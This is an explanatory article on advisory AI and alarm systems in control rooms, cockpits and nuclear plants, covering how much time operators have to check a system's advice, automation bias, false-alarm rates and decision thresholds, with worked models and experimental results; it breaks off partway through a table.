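# Advisory AI systems for operators who cannot check complex data in time

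## What is an advisory system, and when can its operator not check it?

In control rooms, cockpits and traffic centres, computers reduce large amounts of data to a picture, a warning or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do. The control room of TotalEnergies' refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, is an ordinary example. Its operators run a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy leftover oil until it cracks into lighter products and solid coke. Frederic Robert, a senior engineer at TotalEnergies, told a Honeywell users' conference that power fluctuations kept upsetting the steam supply, and that pressure disturbances could trip a compressor and shut the plant down, leading to flaring and fines. He said the operators needed to switch off equipment the unit could spare ("shedding load") before the compressor tripped, but did not have enough time (Control Global, *Honeywell's predictive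 AI proves itself at TotalEnergies*, 2025).

TotalEnergies then tried a machine-learning system from Honeywell that forecasts steam disturbances from the plant's own data. It warned of five pressure dips, on average 12 minutes ahead, and the operators used the warnings to shed load and keep the compressor running. When such a warning arrives, the steam pressure on the screen is probably still normal, even if a dip is coming. If the operator sheds load and the forecast was wrong, the plant loses a little production, but if the operator waits and it was right, the compressor may shut down. The operator has perhaps a few minutes to find out whether the forecast is right.

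An advisory system, such as Honeywell's forecaster, processes data and gives an operator information, a warning or a recommendation, but does not itself act. The operator is the person who decides and acts on the process or vehicle, whether in a control room, a cockpit, a signal box or an air traffic centre. An advisory system need not use artificial intelligence, so the definition covers alarm panels with fixed limits as well as neural networks.

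### From sensor to action

Data passes through instruments and software before it reaches a person. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, lists the parts of a running AI system, including sensors, data sources, the model, the user interface, the operators and the actuators, meaning the valves, motors and switches that change the plant. The process in the coker is roughly as follows. Instruments measure steam pressure and other quantities, the control system collects the readings, and software turns them into a forecast, which appears on a screen. The operator decides whether to believe the forecast and which equipment to sacrifice, then switches that equipment off through the control system. The plant responds, and the instruments measure its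 new state.

An error can enter at any step before the screen, and the operator may be unable to tell where it came from. For example, a drifting pressure gauge and a bad model can produce the same high-confidence warning.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, proposed the usual division of this work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Its main point was that a designer can automate each stage to a different extent. For example, a system might do all of the gathering, most of the analysis and none of the choosing. A system's degree of automation is how much of the work across all four stages it does for the operator.

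| Stage | In the coker pilot | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measuring steam pressure and collecting the readings | System |
| Analysing it | Forecasting a pressure dip | System |
| Choosing an action | Deciding whether to shed load, and which load | Operator |
| Carrying it out | Switching the equipment off | Operator |

An advisory system can take over any of the first three stages but not the fourth. The same pilot included a second Honeywell tool that, unlike the forecaster, helps operators choose an action. When an alarm comes in, it searches past data, alarm logs and process diagrams for earlier occurrences and offers the responses that worked then.

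Adelard instead sorts AI systems by autonomy into four levels. At the two lowest, "information" and "advice", the system takes no action. A system at the information level retrieves or assembles data and leaves the interpretation to the operator, as a language model does when it finds the right page of a manual. A system at the advice level suggests something, and the operator has to accept any suggested action before it happens. This level also includes systems that pick out anomalies for attention, such as software that marks a person on a security camera feed. By this definition, Honeywell's pressure forecast is advice even though it contains no instruction. (In the ordinary, wider sense, advice is anything an advisory system shows an operator, including a plain reading.) The two schemes do not match exactly, because the analysis stage includes some systems that Adelard classes as information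 and others that it classes as advice.

Adelard separates information from advice because an operator can usually verify information by some other means. Checking advice is much harder because the operator would need to understand why the system made the suggestion. This distinction seems right for a retrieved document but less convincing for a summary, which can mislead by leaving something out. Adelard itself points out that omissions are harder to spot than false statements. Even for information, it says a key question is whether the operator will have the time, experience and knowledge to identify an error. It adds that a plant may be buying the system precisely to increase throughput or to get by with less skilled, cheaper operators.

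### The time condition

The "time" part of that question can be put as an inequality. Available time is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. Within it the operator has to notice the advice, check it and act:

*noticing time + checking time + acting time ≤ available time*

Checking time here means the time the operator needs to find out, from evidence other than the advice, whether the advice is right. An operator who does not have enough time for this can still follow or ignore the advice, but must decide without completing a check.

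Suppose a warning arrives 12 minutes before the operator must finish shedding load. If noticing the warning takes one minute and shedding load takes five, six minutes remain for checking. That is enough time to telephone the people who run the boilers, but probably not to send someone across the site to read a gauge. If the warning arrives only five minutes before the deadline, the operator has no time to check anything, and would finish a minute late even by acting as soon as they noticed it.

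Real warnings vary in this way, and an average hides the variation. Four warnings at 14 minutes and one at 4 have an average of 12. An operator would want to know the shortest of the five warnings in the Port Arthur pilot, but neither Control Global nor Honeywell (2025), which called the results preliminary, gives it. The 12 minutes are also measured up to a pressure dip or an alarm, and the last moment when shedding load still works may be earlier or later. Although 12 minutes was within the target range of 10 to 15, Robert's team concluded that the steam forecasts could benefit from windows of 15 to 25.

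A forecast gives the operator more time by moving the first sign of trouble earlier. But the earlier a warning comes, the less evidence of the problem there is likely to be in the plant, and the fewer readings the operator can compare with the forecast. Twenty-five minutes before a dip, there may be nothing abnormal to see. So the operator's ability to check the forecast does not grow in proportion to the warning time, and in some cases the extra time may help the operator act but not check.

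Adelard expects that where AI processes vast amounts of data, operators will be unable to verify results systematically and will have to rely on trust. That rules out recomputing the forecast by hand, but an operator can still look for one observation that would be different if the advice were wrong. If a dip follows from trouble on the power supply, for example, a quick look at the supply may show whether the advice is right. Good operators presumably do this all the time. Even when they have time for such a check, it may not make their decisions more accurate than the system's advice alone.

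An operator can act on advice first and investigate afterwards if the recommended action has minor consequences and is easy to undo. Shedding a small amount of non-critical load may well be an example. Being unable to check the advice in time matters most when a wrong action would itself do serious harm, such as shutting down a plant that other people depend on or turning a ship.

Adelard applies similar reasoning to human oversight in general. Supervision works only if the operator can tell when to intervene and can still reach a safe state. For example, the safety driver in a self-driving car has to recognise unsafe driving early enough to stop. Yet Adelard also considers a "human in the loop", a person who mediates all or key decisions, the most realistic arrangement for AI in the nuclear industry. It warns that this arrangement may not suit rapid decisions or high volumes of data, which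 is when an operator would most want a computer's help. Adelard's two positions can both hold if nuclear operators keep to decisions that leave time for a person, but someone has to show that each use does so, and having a person in the loop doesn't show it.

### Why a check fails

A check can fail because the operator has too little time, has no independent evidence, or lacks the skill to make it. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

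A check is independent if its evidence would not be wrong for the same reason as the advice. Honeywell's forecaster draws its data from the refinery's control system, which is also where control-room screens normally get theirs. If a steam-pressure instrument has drifted, the forecast and the trend line on the screen may well be wrong in the same way, and an operator who compares them will find that they agree. Spending longer on the comparison would not reveal the error. A second instrument with its own connection to the pipe, a colleague at the boilers, or a look out of the window would help more. Robert named weather among the factors that could improve the predictions if the AI analysis included them, so an operator who can see a storm coming may have evidence that the forecaster lacks.

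An operator may also lack the skill to check the system. Control Global reports that new operators at Port Arthur often struggled to identify developing situations they had never met. Even with plenty of time and a second instrument, such an operator may not understand the reading. Skill also affects how long a check takes. A veteran may recognise a pattern in seconds, while a newcomer has to open three displays and a manual, so a warning that gives the veteran enough time may come too late for the newcomer.

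Adelard's remark about less skilled operators is relevant to Experion Cognition, a newer platform that Honeywell has also announced. *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition, Bringing Autonomous Control Rooms Closer to Reality*, in SME Channels, says the platform can increase the operator's scope of responsibilities and help less experienced people run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. A plant that used it for both purposes would give operators less time for each problem, while their inexperience would make each check take longer. A newcomer may do better with good advice than without it, but the plant's safety then rests on the quality of the advice, and the operator's agreement adds little assurance.

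Operators with enough time, evidence and skill to check a system's advice may still not do so. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or to take the absence of a warning as reassurance, instead of checking other evidence. Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Automation bias does the most harm to operators who have lost this awareness, because they have no assessment of their own to compare with the advice.

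How much checking a system needs depends on how often it is wrong. A warning system can give a false alarm, which is a warning when there is no problem, or it can miss a problem and give no warning. These errors require different checks. A false alarm gives the operator something to investigate, but the operator can catch a miss only by checking the plant even when there is no warning. Too many false alarms can also lead operators to ignore genuine ones, as in Adelard's example of an AI sensor with many false positives.

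The published results from Port Arthur leave out both rates. The five correct forecasts could have come from five warnings, which would be impressive, or from fifty, in which case an operator who shed load at every warning would have done so for nothing nine times in ten. What Honeywell and Control Global have reported is consistent with either, and with any number of dips that came without a warning.

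### What is in use in 2026

Nobody has a proper count of advisory systems in industry. The closest substitute for Britain is a set of 247 examples of industrial AI from 14 sectors, collected by staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 150 came from an anonymous online survey, run mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024. The rest apparently came from HSE's own staff. An automatic classifier sorted the descriptions by topic, placing 25.9% under health and safety management, 21.0% under control of plant or equipment, 16.2% under monitoring of workers and 3.6% under maintenance. It classed the remaining 82 cases, just under a third, as "other".

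These percentages describe the collection, not market shares, because the respondents selected themselves and, according to the paper, are not a statistically representative sample. The classifier got 84% right on a test batch of 100 descriptions. The researchers' scheme has a heading for decision support, but the published breakdowns do not count it, so the survey cannot show how many of the 247 systems advise someone who is short of time.

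Some of the individual examples are plainly time-critical, such as software that warns when a pedestrian and a vehicle come too close, or that alerts workers not to operate a pipeline that is under maintenance. The most common specific use, at 25.1% of cases, is writing safety documents such as risk assessments, which a manager can take a day to check. One respondent who used GPT-4 for this said that management analyses every document rigorously and keeps the model away from high-risk operations. Respondents also reported human approval as a control for safety-critical outputs. This is reasonable for a document, but it cannot simply be applied to a collision warning.

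The survey also offers a hint about skill. Among those who reported using computer vision, 23.5% did not know what kind of AI technology their system used. Chambers and colleagues suspect that many had bought complete camera systems without realising what was inside. People can use a tool competently without knowing how it works, but they will find it harder to guess when it is likely to fail.

Control rooms are further along than the two-year-old survey suggests. In March 2026 Honeywell (2026) put the Port Arthur forecaster on general sale as Experion Operations Assistant, after pilots that included Chevron and TotalEnergies. It combines a site's historical data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of trouble. Honeywell says that in the pilots it made predictions "an average of 5-10 minutes" before alarms would have occurred. The vendor's figure again comes without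 rates of false alarms or misses, and the average is given as a range, presumably because sites differed. By the arithmetic above, five minutes may be enough time to act on a prediction but leaves hardly any to question it.

Honeywell's Experion Cognition makes recommendations, but it can also make decisions and act on the operator's behalf. When it does so, it is no longer an advisory system, and the operator's job changes from judging a suggestion to noticing, and perhaps reversing, an action it has already taken. Honeywell showed a live proof of concept at a petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi and planned to sell the platform from the third quarter of 2026.

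The American nuclear industry has adopted AI quickly but has mostly kept it away from the reactor. Nearly all of the country's 94 reactors were offered AI tools in 2026 and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The best-known tools search documents. Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, installed one at the Diablo Canyon plant in 2024. It has been described as the first generative AI on site at a US nuclear plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. In August 2026 the company and three industry bodies opened a shared assistant, NIVA, to member plants across the fleet, with a troubleshooting function still in development. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) explains that NIVA combines models trained on public regulatory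 documents with the industry's private operating records. Its answers cite the source records, according to Atomic Canyon (2026), so a user who doubts an answer can read the original. Conditions for checking are about as good here as they get, at least when nothing is urgent.

Other products work more directly with equipment data. Nuclearn (2026), another supplier, launched a system in July that reads sensor data together with work orders and procedures to diagnose equipment faults and sort alarms, and said that several nuclear plants were already using it. It advertises diagnosis in minutes. The announcement is mainly about engineers, who can often take longer than that, whereas an operator at the controls may not have the choice. In August, Nuclearn (2026) announced that it would build decision support for operators on data from plant simulators. AI control of a reactor is further off.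 Idaho National Laboratory plans a first demonstration under the name PROMETHEUS, and in February 2026 it brought in the chip-maker Nvidia to help, as POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reported.

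## What can an operator add when there is too little time to check?

A small model shows when an operator who checks some of the advice and follows the rest does better than the system alone. Suppose the advice is right with probability *p*. In a share *r* of cases the operator has time to check it, and in the remaining cases the operator simply follows it. During a check, the operator wrongly rejects right advice with probability *f* and catches wrong advice with probability *c*. An operator who has caught an error may still not know what to do instead, so *g* is the probability of then finding the right action. The share of decisions that turn out right is:

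*accuracy = (1 − r)p + r[p(1 − f) + (1 − p)cg]*

The first term covers the cases with no time for a check. The terms in square brackets cover the checked cases in which the operator keeps right advice or catches and corrects wrong advice.

The table works this through for 10,000 decisions with invented numbers: *p* = 0.95, *c* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.8.

| Cases checked | *f* | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice corrected | Right decisions | Accuracy |
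|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 9,500 | 0.950 |
| All | 0.02 | 190 | 240 | 9,550 | 0.955 |
| One in five | 0.02 | 38 | 48 | 9,510 | 0.951 |
| All | 0.05 | 475 | 240 | 9,265 | about 0.927 |

An operator who checks everything at *f* = 0.02 corrects 240 errors but introduces 190 new ones, so 10,000 checks produce 50 more correct decisions. If the operator has time to check only one case in five, the gain falls to 10. At *f* = 0.05 the operator corrects the same number of errors but introduces more than that, so the plant would be better off without the checks.

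Subtracting *p* from the formula leaves *r*[(1 − *p*)*cg* − *pf*], which is what the operator adds. It is positive only if:

*(1 − p)cg > pf*

To help, the operator has to correct wrong advice more often than they discard right advice. The share *r* drops out of the condition because it only scales the result. If an operator's checks do harm on average, having time for more checks of the same quality increases the harm.

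With these numbers, *f* has to stay below about 2.5%. If the system improves to *p* = 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.5%, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct advice to wrongly override. An operator who made the earlier system more accurate may therefore make the improved one less accurate, even if the operator hasn't changed.

The model also treats a check as either done or not done, but people in a hurry do partial checks. A two-minute version of a ten-minute check probably has a higher *f* and a lower *c*. If the check is cut short enough, the operator would do better to follow the advice without checking it.

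Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied a very similar formula to ten sets of data from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases it was right and the person had first thought otherwise, and people then took the advice only 34% of the time. In another 13% the AI was wrong and the person had been right, and people kept to their own answer 80% of the time. So they threw away right advice in roughly 14 cases out of 100 and escaped wrong advice in roughly 10. On average, following the AI blindly would have been slightly better. (This is arithmetic on averages, and in some of the ten datasets people with advice did beat the AI.)

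Average accuracy can also rise while operators catch fewer errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that resemble the oversight of AI. With the kinds of AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy went up. In the model, lowering *f* by one percentage point saves 95 decisions in 10,000, while lowering *c* by ten points loses 40, so overall accuracy rises. The outcome is still worse if those 40 include the accidents the operator is there to prevent.

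### Checks that share the system's errors

A check that is not independent has a lower *c*. Suppose a drifting pressure gauge causes 400 of the 500 wrong pieces of advice and also feeds the operator's trend line, so the check misses all 400. If the check catches 60 of the other 100 errors and the operator finds the right action for 80% of those 60, the operator corrects 48 errors. If the operator still misreads the screen and rejects right advice 2% of the time, 190 decisions that would have been right become wrong, and accuracy falls to about 0.936.

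A shared model causes the same problem as a shared gauge. Running the forecast again, or opening a second display that gets its values from the same software, will usually reproduce the model's mistake. An operator who trained on a simulator built from the same plant model may even expect the same wrong result.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed this problem with signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell a real signal from noise. They treated the operator and the alarm as two detectors monitoring "partially correlated noisy channels". A detector's sensitivity is the distance between its typical readings in normal and abnormal conditions, relative to the noise. If two equally sensitive detectors have noise with correlation ρ, averaging their readings gives √(2/(1 + ρ)) times the sensitivity of either one alone. The gain is 41%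 when the noise is uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 15% at ρ = 0.5, and under 3% at ρ = 0.9. These are best-case gains because they assume that someone combines the two readings perfectly.

Even an operator who has not seen the AI's advice may make the same errors as the AI. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If the errors had been unrelated, the two rates would have been about equal, so the cases the AI got wrong were presumably also hard for people.

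The procedure still beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, mainly because the AI was right much more often than wrong. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Hospitals can often arrange that, but a control room may not be able to when it has only six minutes left.

### Which cases are hard

The formula's least realistic assumption is probably that *p* and *r* are the same for every case. A system that is right 95% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time in routine operation and much less often during a start-up, a storm or an equipment fault.

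Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9,000 of the 10,000 cases are routine and include 90 errors, while the other 1,000 are unusual and include 410. An operator who has time for 2,000 checks, all on quiet days when cases are routine, corrects about 10 errors and rejects correct advice about 40 times. This is a net loss of 30 correct decisions, whereas the original formula gave a gain of 10 for checking one case in five. This pattern seems likely in practice, because unusual situations tend to leave the operator with less time.

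If the operator can tell which cases are unusual and checks only those, then with the original *f*, *c* and *g* the operator corrects about 197 errors and rejects about 12 pieces of right advice. Accuracy rises to about 0.968, compared with 0.955 from checking everything, for a tenth of the effort. If plants could improve only one thing about how operators check advice, better selection of which cases to check would be a strong candidate.

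However, the same conditions may also confuse the operator. If in unusual cases *c* drops to 0.3 and *g* to 0.5 while *f* rises to 0.2, the operator corrects about 62 errors but rejects 118 correct recommendations. Whether the operator helps therefore depends mainly on how well they understand the situations in which the system is unreliable.

A system can help with selection if its stated confidence is lower when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more the joint accuracy exceeded that of the person or the AI alone. On a scale from 0.5 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation), an increase of 0.1 was associated with a gain about two percentage points larger.

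*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) divided the work of checking facts in language models' answers between people and an AI assistant. People took the cases where the AI had low confidence, and were more accurate on them than the AI. Giving those people AI assistance as well helped at first, but as they improved with practice, the leading forms of assistance began to make them less accurate.

The forecaster's confidence won't reveal the drifting gauge, because a forecaster that relies on the gauge can be highly confident in a wrong forecast. The operator needs some other reason to suspect the gauge, such as knowing that a technician worked on it yesterday.

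### Warnings of rare events

Accuracy is a misleading measure when a system monitors for a rare event. Suppose the event occurs once in 1,000 cases, and the system detects 99% of events and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. In 100,000 cases, it detects 99 of the 100 events and gives 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. About 9% of its 1,098 warnings are real.

This system is right in 99% of cases, but a system that never gave a warning would be right in 99.9%, because it would be wrong only about the 100 events. To make even half the warnings real without losing any detections, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. The absence of a warning is very informative, because only one in about 99,000 cases without a warning contains an event.

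*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies this reasoning to cars, where collisions are so rare that most alarms from even a good detector will be false. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point about very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

Measured rates of false or unnecessary alerts in air traffic control vary widely. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts that aircraft were getting too close to each other at five American centres, and found that 47% were false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of such alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route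 were unnecessary. "Unnecessary" is a wider category than "false", since a controller may already be dealing with a real conflict when the alert sounds. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a system in West Africa and judged 313 of them false.

### When to act on a warning that is probably false

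An operator who cannot check a warning has to weigh two costs. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, *M* the extra cost of failing to act on a real event, and *q* the chance that the warning is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *qM*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *q*)*F* < *qM*, which rearranges to:

*q > F/(F + M)*

In the warning system above, where 9% of warnings are real, acting on every warning is right if a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Many industrial cases easily meet that condition. If shedding load costs $10,000 in lost production and a compressor trip costs a further $500,000 (invented figures), the operator should act on any warning with more than about a 2% chance of being real. For the West African alerts, a miss would have to do more than about 157 times as much harm as a false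 alarm. A mid-air collision may well be that harmful, in which case acting on every alert is right, at least for a controller with no other evidence.

Roulston and Smith (2004) applied an equivalent rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Sending six villagers up the hill for an hour at $10 each costs $60, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his cries could be false without any mistake on his part.

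The operator can also use the rule to measure the advantage of an action that can be undone. *F* then covers only the harm done by acting until the operator reverses the action. If *M* is 100 and reversibility cuts *F* from 10 to 1, the threshold falls from about 9% to about 1%, so the operator can act on much weaker evidence. Some actions are harder to reverse than they look. A unit that shuts down in two minutes may take two days to restart, and *F* has to include those two days.

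Waiting is sometimes reversible too. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, point out that the information used to predict aircraft conflicts becomes more reliable the longer a pilot delays a response. An operator who has ten minutes left and needs three to act can therefore watch for a few minutes and still have time to act. Waiting stops being reversible once only three minutes remain, and an operator who misjudges that moment and waits too long can no longer act in time.

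### Crying wolf

The cost rule treats each warning separately, but operators learn from earlier ones. The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to respond late, or not at all, to warnings from a system that has given many false alarms. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while receiving alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. This is a bad strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because warnings with the same known odds are either all worth acting on or all not.

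*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, participants could not check the alarms, and when only 10% were real they eventually responded to about 16% of them. This was still too many. The experiment penalized misses and false alarms equally, so the threshold for responding was a 50% chance that the alarm was real, and ignoring every alarm would have scored best. In a real plant where a miss is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%, and ignoring most alarms would be dangerous. The experiment shows that people readily learn to ignore alarms, but it doesn't show that they would misjudge the harm of a miss or a false alarm in a real plant.

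In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against data that were always correct, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, participants checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. They were right less often when most alarms were real (82% of the time when 70% were real, and 87% when 90% were), because they more often acted without checking. Checking also slowed their other task. When at least half of the alarms were false, they completed about 61 orders, compared with about 75 when checking was impossible. When a later experiment added a third task, participants went back to ignoring some of the alarms.

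Few control rooms offer a perfect check in eight seconds, but air traffic controllers come close because they can look at the radar picture. This may be why Wickens and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect. Centres with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, and controllers often acted before the alert sounded. With only five centres, they could have missed a modest effect. Still, false alarms seem to do the most damage where the alarm is the operator's only evidence.

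Designers can respond to the cry-wolf effect by warning less often, but they usually set thresholds very low to avoid misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related work to this practice. Roulston and Smith calculated the best threshold when people's willingness to act depends on how often warnings are right. Suppose forecasts are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the system warns above a threshold *t*, and people act on a share *t* of its warnings. Then the system warns of a share 1 − *t*² of events, and people respond to the warning in a share *t*(1 − *t*²) of events. When acting costs almost nothing, the best threshold would be near zero if people acted on every warning. With the cry-wolf effect, it is 1/√3, or about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's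 Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

That figure depends on a compliance curve that Roulston and Smith chose for its simplicity, so it is not a suitable basis for setting a plant alarm. When they assumed that confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut the expected cost by less than 5%. They preferred that forecasters issue probabilities and let users apply their own costs, which assumes users have time to do so.

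Sorkin and Woods had similarly shown that an alarm's threshold should be set for the operator and alarm together. Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone, which is not the best one for the pair. An operator with time to investigate can identify false alarms, so a sensitive alarm does little harm. A busy operator can't do this, and each additional false alarm takes time from the real ones. The threshold should therefore depend on the operator's workload, and Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from this. As Wickens and Colcombe summarise the analysis, the pair may outperform the operator alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

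Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments are a reason not to raise thresholds too far. Student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while an imperfect alert helped them watch for other aircraft. In one experiment the alert made as many misses as false alarms, and in the other it made four times as many false alarms as misses. The pilots complied less with the alert when it made more false alarms, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. This is probably because an alert that rarely misses lets pilots look away from the traffic display while it is silent. Pilots who expect misses have to keep looking, and lose much of the time the alert was meant to save.

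## How do people use a system's advice when they are short of time?

A pilot who looks away from the instruments while an aid is silent will miss any problem the aid fails to detect. Psychologists working with NASA studied this in the 1990s by putting pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction that other evidence contradicts.

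*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors in a simple flight simulation. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the simulation in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over about 67 minutes, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. A gauge that entered its red zone stayed there for only ten seconds, but the students only had to glance at another part of the screen to check it. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

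Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Even so, they gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for students without the aid.

A student who simply obeyed the aid would have scored 88, and the actual students scored about the same. They failed to respond correctly to about five of its 88 correct prompts, presumably in part because they were busy with the joystick, but they made up for about 5.6 of its 12 failures. In the earlier formula, *p* is 0.88, *f* is about 0.06 and *cg* is about 0.47.

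In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs followed as many wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as people working alone. The "co-pilot" in each pair also had multiplication problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference either. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

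Pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but almost all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They did not defend the shutdown as a precaution, although acting on a warning that may be false can be reasonable when missing a real one would do great harm.

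### Hurry helps if the checks were doing harm

None of these experiments varied the time people had. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied it in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, where operators of a simulated drone searched for targets with an automated aid. Operators under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable.

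The formula may explain this. Someone in a hurry checks less, which lowers both *f*, the chance of rejecting right advice, and *c*, the chance of catching wrong advice. Suppose that *f* is 0.05, *c* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.8, and that hurry halves *f* and *c*. The net effect of the operator's checking then halves too, whether it helps or harms. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, an unhurried operator loses 235 correct decisions in 10,000 by checking, and a hurried one loses about 118. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, the unhurried operator gains 1,620 and the hurried one gains 810.

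*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), a follow-up, fits this account. It explains that unhurried people had tended to overrule a highly reliable aid and so did worse than the aid itself, whereas hurried people followed its advice and equalled or beat it. The benefit was smaller for targets that were easy to find, presumably because people can check those well and so gain less by skipping the check.

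Rice and colleagues thought time pressure might overcome people's reluctance to use reliable aids. Using time pressure this way would be risky in a control room, where an aid with a good average record may still be unreliable in unusual conditions.

People who get used to following a system's advice under time pressure may also keep following it when they have more time. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had to hurry in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule the aid. This served them well because the aid was so accurate. But an operator who learns to comply during rapid simulator drills may keep complying on a quiet shift, when there is time to check.

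### Advice before or after a first judgement

A designer can also change when the advice appears. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some worked without an aid, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the advice appeared before people inspected the image, and the shorter time reduced performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice appeared after people inspected the image but before they made a final decision, and the shorter time reduced performance only for those without an aid.

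Neither experiment showed the improvement under time pressure that Rice and colleagues found with their reliable aid. In both, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have.

People may check a system's advice less under time pressure even when their performance holds steady. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people look for target letters in a simulated medical image and used mouse movements to track how much of it they searched. With a highly reliable aid, time pressure again did not measurably reduce performance. But people searched less when hurried, and less when they had the aid, which suggests they followed it without checking thoroughly. The person and the aid together were always less sensitive than the aid alone.

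*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders of advice directly. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It scored 0.70, with half marks for inferior medicines. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and some of them saw a clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. Over-reliance here is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people's answers matched.

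| AI's advice | Clock | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
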